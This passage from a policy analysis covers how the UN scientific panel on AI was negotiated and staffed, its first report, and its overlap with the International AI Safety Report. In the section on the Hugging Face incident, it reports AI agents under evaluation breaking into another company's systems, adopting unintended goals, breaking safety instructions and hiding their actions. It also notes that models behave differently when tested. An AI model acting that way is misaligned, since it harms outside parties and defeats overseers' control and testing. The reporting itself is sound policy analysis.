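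The UK has answered part of this objection. The writers control the content, Mila shares the administrative work, and an open licence allows anyone to reuse most of the text. Ministers also promised to provide the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a suitable international home (UK government, 2025). These arrangements protect the text fairly well from British interference, but they do much less to protect the report if the UK loses interest in it.

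Because Bengio, as chair, has the last word on the text, readers who disagree with him may also wonder how far he can keep his own views out of it. He is a prominent voice on the dangers of advanced AI, and he told Transformer, speaking for himself, that an international agreement would be in countries' rational interest. Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, are both known for arguing that AI will change society gradually, much as earlier technologies did. Their presence offers some reassurance because it makes it harder to leave the sceptical case out of the report, although they have no veto either.

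Only 29 countries, about 15 per cent of the UN's membership, have a nominee on the panel, and Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda are the only ones from sub-Saharan Africa. The rules call for a review of the membership after each summit, but by February 2026 the panel still consisted of governments from the Bletchley list, without the United States and with New Zealand added. A larger panel would have been slower to assemble. Countries without a nominee can still read the report, but reading it gives them no influence over which questions it covers.

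Developing countries have seats on the panel but little else. The rules provide for no regional quotas, travel fund or capacity-building programme. In his foreword to the 2026 edition, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw tied AI safety to inclusion and called for fair access to computing power and data. The report cannot provide that access because it makes no recommendations and has no money to spend.

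This makes the narrower scope more contentious. For a country that imports its AI systems, biased loan decisions or misuse of personal data may be more immediate worries than loss of control. Bengio replies that other assessments, including the UN AI Panel's, cover those subjects. He co-chairs the UN panel (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026), so he is also well placed to prevent overlap. The division is sensible if the other assessments are as thorough, but otherwise the harms that matter most to many poorer countries will get less careful study.

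### After 2026

No third edition appears to have been announced by late 2026. The 2024 rules required the secretariat to look for ways to continue the work beyond that year, and the UK's commitment to provide staff has no end date. But governments have not agreed on the long-term host that was supposed to take over from the UK.

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Bengio and two members of the Mila secretariat, reports that the summits have hosts through 2028, so a further edition would have meetings to inform. The paper criticises the summits' continued reliance on informal governance, agendas set by each host and an ad hoc secretariat. It recommends a more durable secretariat and separate technical meetings, so that work on frontier AI does not suffer as the summits grow.

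## How the United Nations negotiated its scientific panel on AI

The Safety Report started from a short summit statement and one willing host. The UN AI Panel needed a founding text that none of the General Assembly's 193 members would oppose, and the members negotiated it for eight months in 2025. Midway through, the draft included a plenary of governments, as developing countries wanted. The final resolution dropped the plenary and created a panel of 40 experts.

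### From an advisory body to a mandate

UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up a temporary High-Level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. Many countries had little say in international AI governance. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) cites a UN count of 118 countries that had joined none of the influential international processes on AI. In September 2024, the advisory body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, recommended an international scientific panel and a global policy dialogue on AI.

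The advisory body's final report supported a proposal that governments were already negotiating. Sweden and Zambia were leading talks on the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital policy. They had put both bodies in its first draft before the report came out, according to *Zero Draft for the Global Digital Compact made available* by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, therefore oversimplifies slightly in calling the panel the direct product of the report's recommendation.

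Governments adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the wider Pact for the Future. After that, governments that doubted the need for a panel could argue only about its design, as with the chemicals panel after 2022. The President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain to lead the talks, according to Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process on defining AI Scientific Panel*.

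The ambassadors consulted governments and outside organisations, then summarised what they had heard in the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The paper outlined a more ambitious panel than the one governments eventually created. That panel would have looked for emerging developments, given early warnings and started "targeted research on capacity-building gaps". The ambassadors issued their first full draft on 19 March 2025. Governments reviewed it five times before the first rewrite, according to the calendar in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*.

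### What the blocs wanted

The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of 134 developing countries at the UN, wanted a panel much like the IPCC. In February 2025 it proposed a plenary of government representatives, a bureau elected by member states, and working groups of independent scientists (Group of 77, 2025). It also wanted the panel, unlike the IPCC, to be able to commission studies where knowledge was lacking, particularly about developing countries. Such studies would have helped to fill the geographic gaps in published research.

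The ambassadors' summary of 28 February suggested that a selection committee oversee the choice of experts. In March the Group of 77 (2025) strongly rejected this because it wanted member states to elect the bureau. It argued that balancing political legitimacy and scientific credibility required several tiers, with defined roles for governments and scientists. It also asked for fellowships or training, citing similar schemes at the IPCC and IPBES, and for full openness about funding. It saw no need for a later high-level review of the panel and gave no reason, but a review would let opponents reopen the terms.

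The European Union put scientific independence first. It also wanted companies, academics and campaign groups to join governments in the new policy forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, the EU's representative said both had been consistent priorities, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

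Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, recalls in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations that countries disagreed over whether the panel should be independent of governments, as the richer ones insisted, but widely supported its independence from large technology companies. Industry pays for much AI research, and this funding favours commercial uses over the study of social effects. Governments also distrusted the UN agencies' rivalry and wanted the agencies to give the panel administrative help but stay out of its decisions.

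Some outsiders proposed compromises. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) suggested a council of 40 member states alongside a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts, with four working groups. Governments would have had a formal role without all 193 having to agree, but states left off the council would have had less reason to feel bound by its work.

### How the draft changed

The negotiators produced six texts in just over five months:

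| Text | Experts | Who chooses them | Governments' role afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, 19 March | 20 on an expert committee, 40 on an advisory committee | The Secretary-General appoints the 20; the Assembly elects the 40 | Discuss the findings at the Dialogue |
| Revision 1, 15 May | 40 | A committee of 20; governments elect half and the Secretary-General appoints half | Meet twice a year as a "Plenary on AI" |
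| Revision 2, 4 June | 40 | The Secretary-General proposes a closed list; the Assembly appoints | Comment on one update a year in the Assembly |
| Revision 3, 24 June | 40, at most two of one nationality | The Secretary-General proposes a list; the Assembly appoints | Comment on up to two updates a year |
| Revision 4, 17 July | 40, at most two of one affiliation | As in revision 3, without a reference to governments' nominations | As in revision 3 |
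| Resolution, 26 August | 40, at most two of one nationality or affiliation | As in revision 3, with governments' nominations restored | As in revision 3 |

In the first draft, the smaller committee, made up of 20 experts picked by the Secretary-General, would have run the panel. According to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, it would have defined the research areas, set up the working groups and overseen every report. The advisory committee, made up of 40 experts elected by governments, would have assisted it. ICC (2025), a business organisation, liked the panel's composition, which it thought small and agile enough to keep up with the technology.

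The first revision came closest to what developing countries had asked for. It merged the two committees and added the Plenary on AI, a subsidiary body of the Assembly that would discuss the panel's work and offer input. This plenary would still have been much weaker than the IPCC's. The powers listed in CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* do not include approving reports.

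Twenty days later the ambassadors removed both the plenary and the appointment committee, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. CADE gave no reason, but the most likely one is the richer countries' opposition to government influence. In *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), Global Partners Digital, a group that campaigns on digital rights, credited the first revision with important improvements. But by mid-June it reported serious concerns about whether the new bodies would be transparent and effective.

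After that, the argument about governments' influence moved to the choice of experts. Under the second and third revisions, the Secretary-General had to give "due consideration" to member states' nominations. The fourth revision dropped this requirement, but the final text restored it. The Group of 77 (2025) named "meaningful participation in nomination processes" among its priorities on the day of adoption, so the wording was probably a concession to the bloc. The third revision also tightened the rule on conflicts of interest by requiring candidates to disclose their interests, which the second had only encouraged.

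The panel's scope narrowed early in the negotiations. The first draft covered AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and impacts, but the May draft no longer listed capabilities. This omission probably makes little difference, since assessing a system's risks requires considering what it can do. The May draft also limited the panel to synthesising existing research, which excluded the studies that developing countries had wanted to commission.

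### The limit to non-military AI

The second revision mentioned the military only indirectly, by noting that the Compact's commitments covered the non-military domain. According to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, the third explicitly said the same of the resolution itself. The fourth revision and the final text went further and limited "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue" to the non-military domain.

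The limit depends on what people use AI for, and many systems have both civilian and military uses. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help a criminal, a company's security team or an army. The panel may assess published research on what such a model can do and how criminals might misuse it, but not how armed forces use it, even if that use is the most dangerous. Its first report therefore left out military AI and lethal autonomous weapons.

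### What the resolution provides

Under the text that the UN General Assembly adopted, the Secretary-General publishes criteria, issues an open call and recommends 40 experts for the Assembly to appoint. He must weigh expertise, range of disciplines, region and gender, and consider candidates from countries at different levels of technological development. UN employees cannot be members. Members serve for three years in their personal capacity, not as representatives of their countries, and must disclose their interests throughout their term.

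The experts elect two co-chairs, who must include one from a developing country and one from a developed country, and up to three vice-chairs. They can set up working groups and consult outside specialists informally. Each year they must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive summary report", and they can add thematic briefs as they see fit.

The panel presents its report at the Global Dialogue, and its co-chairs also update the Assembly up to twice a year "to hear views". The European Union's *EU Statement* (2026) dates one such session, with co-chairs Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, to 19 June 2026. Governments could therefore comment on the panel's work before it published its first report on 1 July. But the resolution does not require the experts to answer those comments or change anything because of them.

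### The Global Dialogue

In the same resolution, the Assembly created the Dialogue for the political discussion that it kept out of the panel. Governments and other interested parties meet for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Their subjects include safe AI systems, gaps in countries' capacity, human rights, human oversight, open-source models and how to make national approaches compatible. Two co-chairs, again one from each group of countries, choose the main topics and write a summary.

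Governments struggled to agree on what the Dialogue should produce. The Group of 77 wanted policy recommendations and shared frameworks for governance. The first revision of the draft resolution would have led to a declaration for the Assembly to adopt, but the second replaced this with a chapter in the 2027 review of the Compact. The third called for consultations on a resolution on AI governance, and the fourth called for negotiations on a declaration. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes this as the fourth revision's main substantive change.

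Under the final text, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, will hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas", which will feed into the review. Developing countries thus obtained a process for governments to agree on an outcome, but the resolution does not call for a declaration or make the common understandings binding.

### Existing bodies and the missing clause on duplication

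Unlike the mandates of the biodiversity, chemicals and AMR panels, resolution 79/325 has no clause against duplication. It does not mention the Safety Report, the OECD or GPAI. The Elements Paper repeated the Compact's instruction that the panel draw on "existing national, regional and international initiatives and research networks". That phrase is missing from the second revision and every later text, although the resolution still recalls the Compact as a whole.

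The resolution's provisions mostly concern the UN's own agencies. It encourages them, "within their respective mandates and resources", to consider the panel's and the Dialogue's contributions when they help countries build capacity. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which a new panel must avoid repeating the agencies' work. The Assembly also asked the Secretary-General to arrange staff support "within existing resources and mandates", using the UN's Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, among others.

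The wording on staff settled a dispute over which UN bodies would support the panel. The first draft named three: the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO. The second revision named none. Oweke reports that governments were unwilling to give the job to the digital office and preferred to draw on all the agencies with mandates on AI. This makes it harder for any one agency to claim the panel as its own, but it also leaves no agency clearly responsible if the support is poor.

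Overlap was a more open issue for the Dialogue. The Elements Paper had suggested "combining existing meetings and fora", which the Group of 77 strongly rejected. It wanted a new platform unconstrained by other UN initiatives on AI. As a compromise, the Dialogue is a separate meeting held alongside existing conferences, starting with the ITU's AI for Good summit in Geneva in 2026. This saves travel, but the Group of 77 had not wanted the location to rotate because that could make it harder for developing countries to take part. The EU later asked for the Dialogue to recognise existing international work on AI and avoid splitting the rules into competing systems, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges UN AI dialogue to unite global rules, avoid system clashes*.

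The missing clause gives the panel more freedom, because no agency can cite the mandate to stop it from studying a subject. The AMR panel's hosts might use that panel's mandate this way. But governments also did not ask the experts to show what each report would add to existing ones. Since the Safety Report was already assessing much of the same research, the experts had to work out for themselves how to divide the work between the panel and that report.

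### What developing countries obtained, and where

The developing countries' demands had very different fates. Most of what they won on seats applies to the panel, and most of what they won on capacity building went to the Dialogue or to UN agencies:

| Demand | In the panel | In the Dialogue or elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| A body of governments | No plenary, only updates to the Assembly | An annual meeting that all governments can join |
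| Fair representation | Regional balance and one co-chair, but no quotas | One co-chair of each Dialogue |
| New studies of neglected questions | Existing research only | Agencies may research capacity building |
| Fellowships and training | None | A topic for the Dialogue; agencies may offer "tailored assistance" |
| Money | Voluntary contributions, with donors' names public | Travel support, also voluntary |

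The wording on capacity building weakened during the talks. In the third revision, the Assembly would have decided that the panel and Dialogue "shall contribute", with the agencies, to international cooperation on capacity building. In the final text, the Assembly only "stresses" that their work will inform such efforts. The panel can describe what countries lack, such as computing power or training, but it has no programme to supply it. By comparison, capacity building is a formal function of both IPBES and the chemicals panel.

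The Group of 77 told the Assembly at the adoption that its "considerable flexibility" did not mean it would compromise on capacity building. In February 2026 it was still asking for affordable finance, technology transfer and access to data (Group of 77, 2026). Guterres has proposed a separate Global Fund on AI, but in July Fudan University still listed how to pay for it and run it among the questions that need study.

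The resolution gives the panel no budget of its own. The panel's first report lists the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and one foundation, the Omidyar Network, as donors. The donors' names are public, as developing countries wanted, but the resolution does not prohibit earmarking. A donor could therefore offer to pay only for a brief on a subject it cares about, and the experts would have to decide whether to accept.

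### The appointment vote

The United States did not ask for a vote when the Assembly adopted the resolution in August 2025, although it forced one the same morning on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states. The UN's press summary records no American statement about the AI panel that day.

On 12 February 2026, when the General Assembly met to appoint the panel's members, the United States asked for a vote. The Assembly approved the Secretary-General's list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Another 72 member states did not vote.

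The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid and should not try to regulate a technology that would shape economic and strategic competition. She also said the United States would not cede authority to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained of "the non-transparent way" the panel was chosen, Newsday reported.

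The complaint about regulation does not fit the panel, which may only assess existing research and may not prescribe policy. It fits the Dialogue slightly better, which is meant to lead to common understandings, but these would not be binding. The complaint about selection is stronger, because the resolution did not require the Secretary-General to explain why he preferred one qualified candidate to another. The resolution did require published criteria and an open call, and the UN digital office, the ITU and UNESCO reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. But with about 65 candidates for each seat, the Secretary-General still had a great deal of discretion.

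Governments also had to accept or reject the list of 40 members as a whole. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it had "serious reservations" about the expert whom Russia had nominated. Its representative said this expert had close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a large state-owned bank. The UN's summary gives no reason for the votes of Paraguay or Tunisia.

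Other speakers told the new members what they expected. China wanted capacity building to be a "core issue" in the panel's work, and Iran wanted the panel to listen to developing countries. The EU, with 15 other countries, stressed scientific excellence and independence. The British representative urged the experts to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and then to publish those procedures.

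### Who the members are

The 40 members come from all five of the UN's regional groups. Counting Russia and Turkey as part of Europe, Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) puts the number of European members at 12. China, Germany and the United States each have two members, the most that the resolution allows. The United States and China could each have supplied many more qualified candidates, so this limit leaves more seats for countries with small research communities.

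The members work in universities, companies, civil society, government and international organisations. The two Americans are Vipin Kumar, who teaches at the University of Minnesota, and Martha Palmer, who has retired from the University of Colorado. The two Chinese members are Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba Cloud and now directs a research laboratory, and Haitao Song, who heads the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Institute.

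Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. Neither American member is among them, so all four must count towards other countries' limits. The nationality cap therefore does not restrict American companies' presence on the panel, and the affiliation cap would allow each company two employees. The four are a small share of the 40 members, but they will have to assess risks that their employers help create. The ozone treaty has the same difficulty with industry experts.

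### Experts without a government plenary

Leaving out the plenary let the panel start quickly and prevents any government from holding up its annual report. The Assembly appointed the members less than six months after the resolution. They first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. The chemicals panel, by contrast, spent its first plenary in deadlock.

Part of this speed came from leaving questions open. The resolution does not provide for outside review or specify how the experts should settle disagreements. According to Oweke, governments could not agree on a fuller set of principles and accepted a vague text out of expediency. A plenary of governments decides such rules at the IPCC and IPBES, but the AI panel's experts have to write their own. Until they publish them, governments have little basis for judging whether a report was prepared carefully. This matters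 most for the thematic briefs, which Oweke says receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report.

Governments are also less committed to the panel's findings than to the IPCC's. The 117 governments that voted for the list of members have not approved any of the panel's findings. Without a plenary, developing countries have no regular way to ask why a report neglected their problems. They can ask only at the update sessions, when the Assembly hears from the co-chairs.

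Even so, a plenary on the IPCC's model would have been risky for AI. If it worked by consensus, the United States could have joined and blocked any summary it disliked. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so the government with perhaps the largest economic interest in the findings would have had a veto. If the United States had stayed away, as it now does from the IPCC, the plenary could not have secured its commitment. The panel therefore lost less American support by having no plenary than the comparison with climate suggests, although a plenary might have secured commitments from other governments.

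The Plenary on AI proposed in the first revision would have avoided some of these problems. It would have let governments question the experts and suggest topics without controlling the text. It might still have run into the procedural disputes that stopped the chemicals panel, but the experts could have kept writing during them. It would have been more useful to developing countries than the updates they received, though it would have made the panel somewhat less independent.

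Governments kept the power to reconsider the panel's mandate. During its 82nd session, which starts in September 2027, the Assembly may decide whether to continue the terms of reference of the panel and the Dialogue. The members' term runs until February 2029, so governments could change or end the mandate while the first members are still serving. Governments do not have to approve individual reports, but enough of them must find the first two useful for the panel to continue.

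## The UN AI Panel's first year among existing AI bodies

The UN AI Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and had to present a report to governments in early July. Most of its 40 members had never worked together, and the resolution that created the panel gave them few rules to follow. In February, the Safety Report had already reviewed much of the research the panel would cover. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs that report, became one of the panel's two co-chairs.

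### From the first meeting to the preliminary report

The work of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI included a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online, according to its preliminary report (2026). Co-chair Maria Ressa told reporters on 1 July that the members had written the report in about a month and a half (United Nations, *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*, transcript).

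The United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel had promised an "inaugural annual report" for July. The members called their report "preliminary", and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) announced in a press release that the first comprehensive report would follow in 2027.

The report has a chapter on each of seven subject areas:

- AI science and where it may lead;
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture;
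- the economy;
- security and the environment;
- human rights, information and democracy;
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety;
- governance and reliability.

The report credits all 40 members jointly and does not show who wrote which chapter. Members seem to have divided the work by expertise, since Ressa mentioned a working group on AI's effects on people and said an economist from Singapore had guided the others through the economic research. But readers can't tell whether a member who works for an AI company helped write the chapter on security.

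The report's disclaimer describes a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. Ressa described a stricter standard, calling the text "the minimum we all agree on." She said the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation. The report neither explains how members settled disputes nor records any dissent, whereas the Safety Report's rules let a government's nominee have an objection noted. The panel's report does not grade the certainty of each finding, but it lists seven topics on which members could not draw confident conclusions, including AI's effects on jobs and its use in biological attacks.

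The members relied on existing research, as their mandate requires, although UN News' *‘The science is here’* announced "fresh scientific evidence". Their 386 references include journal articles, preprints that have not been peer reviewed, company documents and news stories. The panel describes wider consultation with outside experts as a later step, and parts of the report show signs of haste. An outside reviewer would probably have noticed that one statistic differs between the summary and the chapter on the economy. According to the summary, over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The claim in the chapter is narrower, that roughly 60 per cent of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940.

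At the launch, the co-chairs repeatedly refused to recommend policies. When an Al Jazeera reporter asked why they had not proposed an international body to examine AI models before release, Bengio replied that recommendations were not the panel's role. The report nonetheless calls for a shift from moderating content to regulating the systems that spread it, and it describes a UN platform as a "promising option" for talks between governments, scientists and AI companies. A government could reasonably object that these passages go beyond assessment.

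### Countries that cannot test the models they use

The panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier AI. Computing power, skilled evaluators and data are concentrated where companies build the systems, so most governments depend on models they cannot build, inspect or audit. The panel sees this as a loss of influence as well as a safety problem. A country that cannot test AI systems has less say in setting standards for them and may lose its specialists to countries that can.

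Using another country's test results would solve only part of the problem. Models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English, and their safeguards may miss local kinds of misuse, such as scams on East African mobile-money services. A test in English would also miss mistakes that occur in other languages. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

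The report suggests that national or regional safety institutes, technical secondments for regulators, and coalitions to pool money and computing power may help. The panel cannot provide any of these. It has given scientific support to developing countries' complaint about capacity but has not increased that capacity. Its own language coverage is also limited, as the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* offers the summary in all six official UN languages but the full text only in English and French.

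### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

Bengio recalled that when the co-chairs met the General Assembly on 19 June, before the report came out, member states asked many questions about unequal access to AI, the concentration of power and national sovereignty. The report has a good deal on all three, though much of the text must have been written by then.

The panel presented its findings at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 6 July. The programme gave it an hour between the opening ceremony and the governments' session (eTrade for all, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026). Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the Dialogue, said it had attracted more than 4,000 participants and representatives of 170 countries (Donmez, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*, 2026). The co-chairs' later summary gave lower figures of more than 3,000 participants and delegations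 from 163 countries (CADE, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*).

The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group of participants to put capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). The panel's report covers both, but it can help more with safety because governments lack information about it, whereas many need money to build capacity.

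There is little evidence of how national delegations used the report, because the best-documented statements came from UN officials and the Dialogue's co-chairs. Guterres called for a pledge on child safety. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, urged governments to protect children without waiting for all 193 member states to agree on a framework. Tammsaar called the risks "very real" but did not want governments to stop innovation.

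Baerbock cited evidence on deepfakes, but it apparently did not come from the panel. According to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), she told delegates that 99 per cent of deepfakes are reportedly sexually suggestive and 96 per cent target women and girls. The panel's report, published five days earlier, puts the share of deepfake videos that target women and girls at 99 per cent. The difference hardly matters for policy, but the panel is supposed to give governments a common set of facts.

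The Dialogue ended with a summary by its co-chairs, as the resolution had provided, rather than a negotiated text. The summary describes "emerging areas of convergence", including capacity, infrastructure, human rights and the protection of children. The panel's report also covers all of these, but governments had been raising most of them since the talks on the panel itself, so the overlap doesn't show that the report changed anyone's mind. Baerbock said the proposed UN fund for AI would go to the Assembly session that began in September, and that it was too early to discuss amounts.

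The panel has promised to take the Dialogue's outcomes into account and "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". This offer goes further than the resolution, which gives governments no power to set the panel's tasks. If the panel honors the offer, developing countries could regain some of the influence over its agenda that they lost when negotiators dropped the plenary.

### The brief on the Hugging Face incident

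Four days after the Dialogue closed, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. (An agent is a system that can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision.) OpenAI's technical report, published in August, dates the attack to 11–13 July. The panel released its first thematic brief, which is about this incident, on 21 September, ten weeks after the attack.

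That is fast for a body of 40 part-time experts spread around the world. Even the IPCC's short technical papers take about six months. The panel could not investigate the attack, because its mandate limits it to existing research. By 26 August, however, OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, had published their own reports. The panel then had nearly four weeks to compare their findings with wider research on AI agents.

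The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief. The panel defines loss of control as a situation where people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio says researchers had long warned of three conditions that could lead to it: an AI system with a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it to do so. In his account, all three came together last summer in a real system, not a laboratory.

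The panel draws two lessons. The simpler one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are not improving as fast as AI systems. The more worrying one is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. Better network security would address the first problem but might not address the second, because a more capable agent could plan around it. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it warns against being reassured by that uncertainty.

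The brief also reviews how aviation, medicine and cybersecurity handle dangerous failures, including through incident reporting and independent scrutiny. The panel doubts that these practices will be enough for more capable agents.

The panel published the brief as an "advance unedited version", the UN's label for a text that has not been fully edited. Governments therefore received it while their leaders were in New York for the Assembly's annual high-level week, but officials may go on citing passages that the panel later changes. Thematic briefs already get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, which makes errors in unedited wording a greater concern.

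It is too early to know whether governments will act on the brief. Guterres later pressed them at a summit in Barbados to create a framework for AI risks, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, but he had been urging them since July not to wait.

The incident also changed the panel's priorities. In July it had named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance among the likely subjects of its briefs. Responding to the incident was sensible, since an early-warning body that ignored such a major event would have looked irrelevant. But the first brief covered a frontier risk already in the Safety Report, and the panel postponed subjects that the report had dropped, such as the environment.

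### Overlap with the Safety Report

The two reports came out five months apart and differ more in breadth and authorship than in their conclusions about risk:

| | Safety Report, February 2026 | UN AI Panel's preliminary report, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emerging risks at the frontier of AI | Benefits, risks and social effects in seven areas |
| Authors | More than 100 contributors; writers mostly at European and North American institutions | 40 members from 37 countries |
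| Review before publication | Outside specialists, companies, civil society and governments' nominees | No outside review described |
| Sources | Published research, some new forecasts and company disclosures | Published research, company disclosures and the Safety Report itself |
| Final say | Bengio, if contributors cannot agree | Broad consensus among the members |

Both reports conclude that AI is improving faster than people's ability to test and control it, and that some models behave differently when they detect a test. The panel's report adds findings on languages, jobs, human rights and the gap between rich and poor countries, but it covers many risks more briefly. For example, it gives biological attacks by non-state actors one paragraph in its list of gaps in the evidence.

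The agreement between the reports is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the panel draws on the 2026 Safety Report. It cites that report in at least seven places, and its reference list includes it twice, as if it were two works. The panel takes from it the "evidence dilemma", the idea that governments must either act on AI before the evidence is clear or wait until it may be too late, and the warning that assurance about safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. Citing a good review saves time, but when a government finds the same claim in both reports, the two may not be independent judgements.

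The panel's FAQ does not make the difficult comparison, which is with the Safety Report. It contrasts the panel with "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives" and describes a gap that no existing body fills, but the Safety Report is now in its second full edition. The panel has a stronger case on representation, because it has members from Burkina Faso, Uganda and Saint Kitts and Nevis, which have no nominee on the Safety Report's advisory panel. It is also a standing UN body, whereas the Safety Report still lacks a permanent host.

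### Bengio's two roles

Bengio knows what each group is planning, so he can keep the two reports from covering the same subjects and share useful evidence between them. In Delhi in February, he named agents that can use passwords and the internet, and interact with each other, as a key emerging risk, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026). The panel's report five months later included a section on agents, and the Hugging Face incident soon seemed to justify the concern.

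But one person's view of which risks matter most now influences both assessments. If he overestimates the danger of losing control of AI, or underestimates some less dramatic harm, both reports could contain the same mistake. He has more influence over the Safety Report, where he has the last word, than on the panel, where he is one of 40 members and shares the chair with Ressa, a journalist whose main concern is disinformation.

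His public advocacy makes the problem harder. On 13 October, three weeks after the panel's brief, he and about 400 other scientists called for an international body to oversee containment standards and incident reporting for AI systems with advanced cyber capabilities, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). At the July launch he had defended this kind of double role, arguing that scientists should speak about policy, but outside the panel, because mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts. He gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example.

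His distinction is reasonable, but it depends on readers trusting him to keep to it. A government that opposes an international regulator can now point out that a co-chair of the panel campaigns for one. If the two groups had different chairs, governments would get more independent assessments, and the groups could still coordinate by publishing which subjects each will cover.

### Other bodies with similar tasks

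The clearest duplication inside the UN concerns deception by AI systems. The panel writes for governments, while a separate Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the Secretary-General, has published a brief on the subject, United Nations University's *Scientific Advisory Board Brief on AI Deception*. The brief's suggested reading includes the 2025 Safety Report and a 2024 survey of AI deception that the panel also cites.

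The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, overlaps more with the Dialogue than with the panel. It held its own AI Governance Dialogue in Geneva in July 2025 and offered the results to the UN's new Dialogue, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The panel has mostly built on the work of UNESCO and the OECD. It cites UNESCO's method for judging how ready a country is for AI, and lists the OECD's database of AI incidents among existing sources instead of starting its own.

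### Staff, money and access to data

The panel's report lists 21 people in its secretariat. Nine are from the UN's digital office, including the coordinator, Amandeep Gill. Oweke wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that governments had been reluctant to put that office in charge. Another nine are rapporteurs from UN agencies and departments, including three from UNESCO and two from the ITU. The other three are from United Nations University and help with drafting and editing.

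The drafting staff answer to the panel on substance, and the UN does not review or approve the findings. The report gives no similar explanation of the rapporteurs' role. Some come from agencies with their own AI programmes, so a clear account of the role would help the panel show that it is independent of those agencies.

The report acknowledges donors' money and help in kind but gives no total budget. Two of the secretariat's staff work on fundraising and logistics, which suggests the panel's funding is not secure. The UN's wider cash shortage probably affects the panel mainly through the agencies that lend it staff. On 30 June the General Assembly agreed, on a trial basis, that the UN would no longer have to return unspent money it had never received. This should ease the pressure on those agencies a little, but it gives the panel no budget of its own. The panel met its July deadline,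 so any effect of the shortage on its work has been modest so far.

The panel has no right to see companies' unpublished data. In its report, it complains that even government experts mostly get the test results that developers choose to share. The panel's own evidence has the same weakness. Its discussion of Mythos, an Anthropic model that found long-hidden flaws in widely used software, relies heavily on accounts by Anthropic and by Mozilla, which used the model to find flaws in Firefox. For the Hugging Face brief, the panel also had reports from outside OpenAI, but it could not require the company to hand over the agents' full records.

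## Where a panel on frontier AI risk could be placed

Researchers and company heads proposed international panels on the risks of frontier AI before governments created the Safety Report or the UN AI Panel. Parts of several of these proposals now exist. But governments still have no panel with a right to see test results for the newest systems, and in late 2026 some government leaders called for rules that would depend on such results.

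### What became of the proposals

In 2023, *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, whose co-authors included Yoshua Bengio, proposed a Commission on Frontier AI to build expert agreement on the opportunities and risks of advanced systems. It proposed a separate Advanced AI Governance Organization to set standards and possibly check that states followed them.

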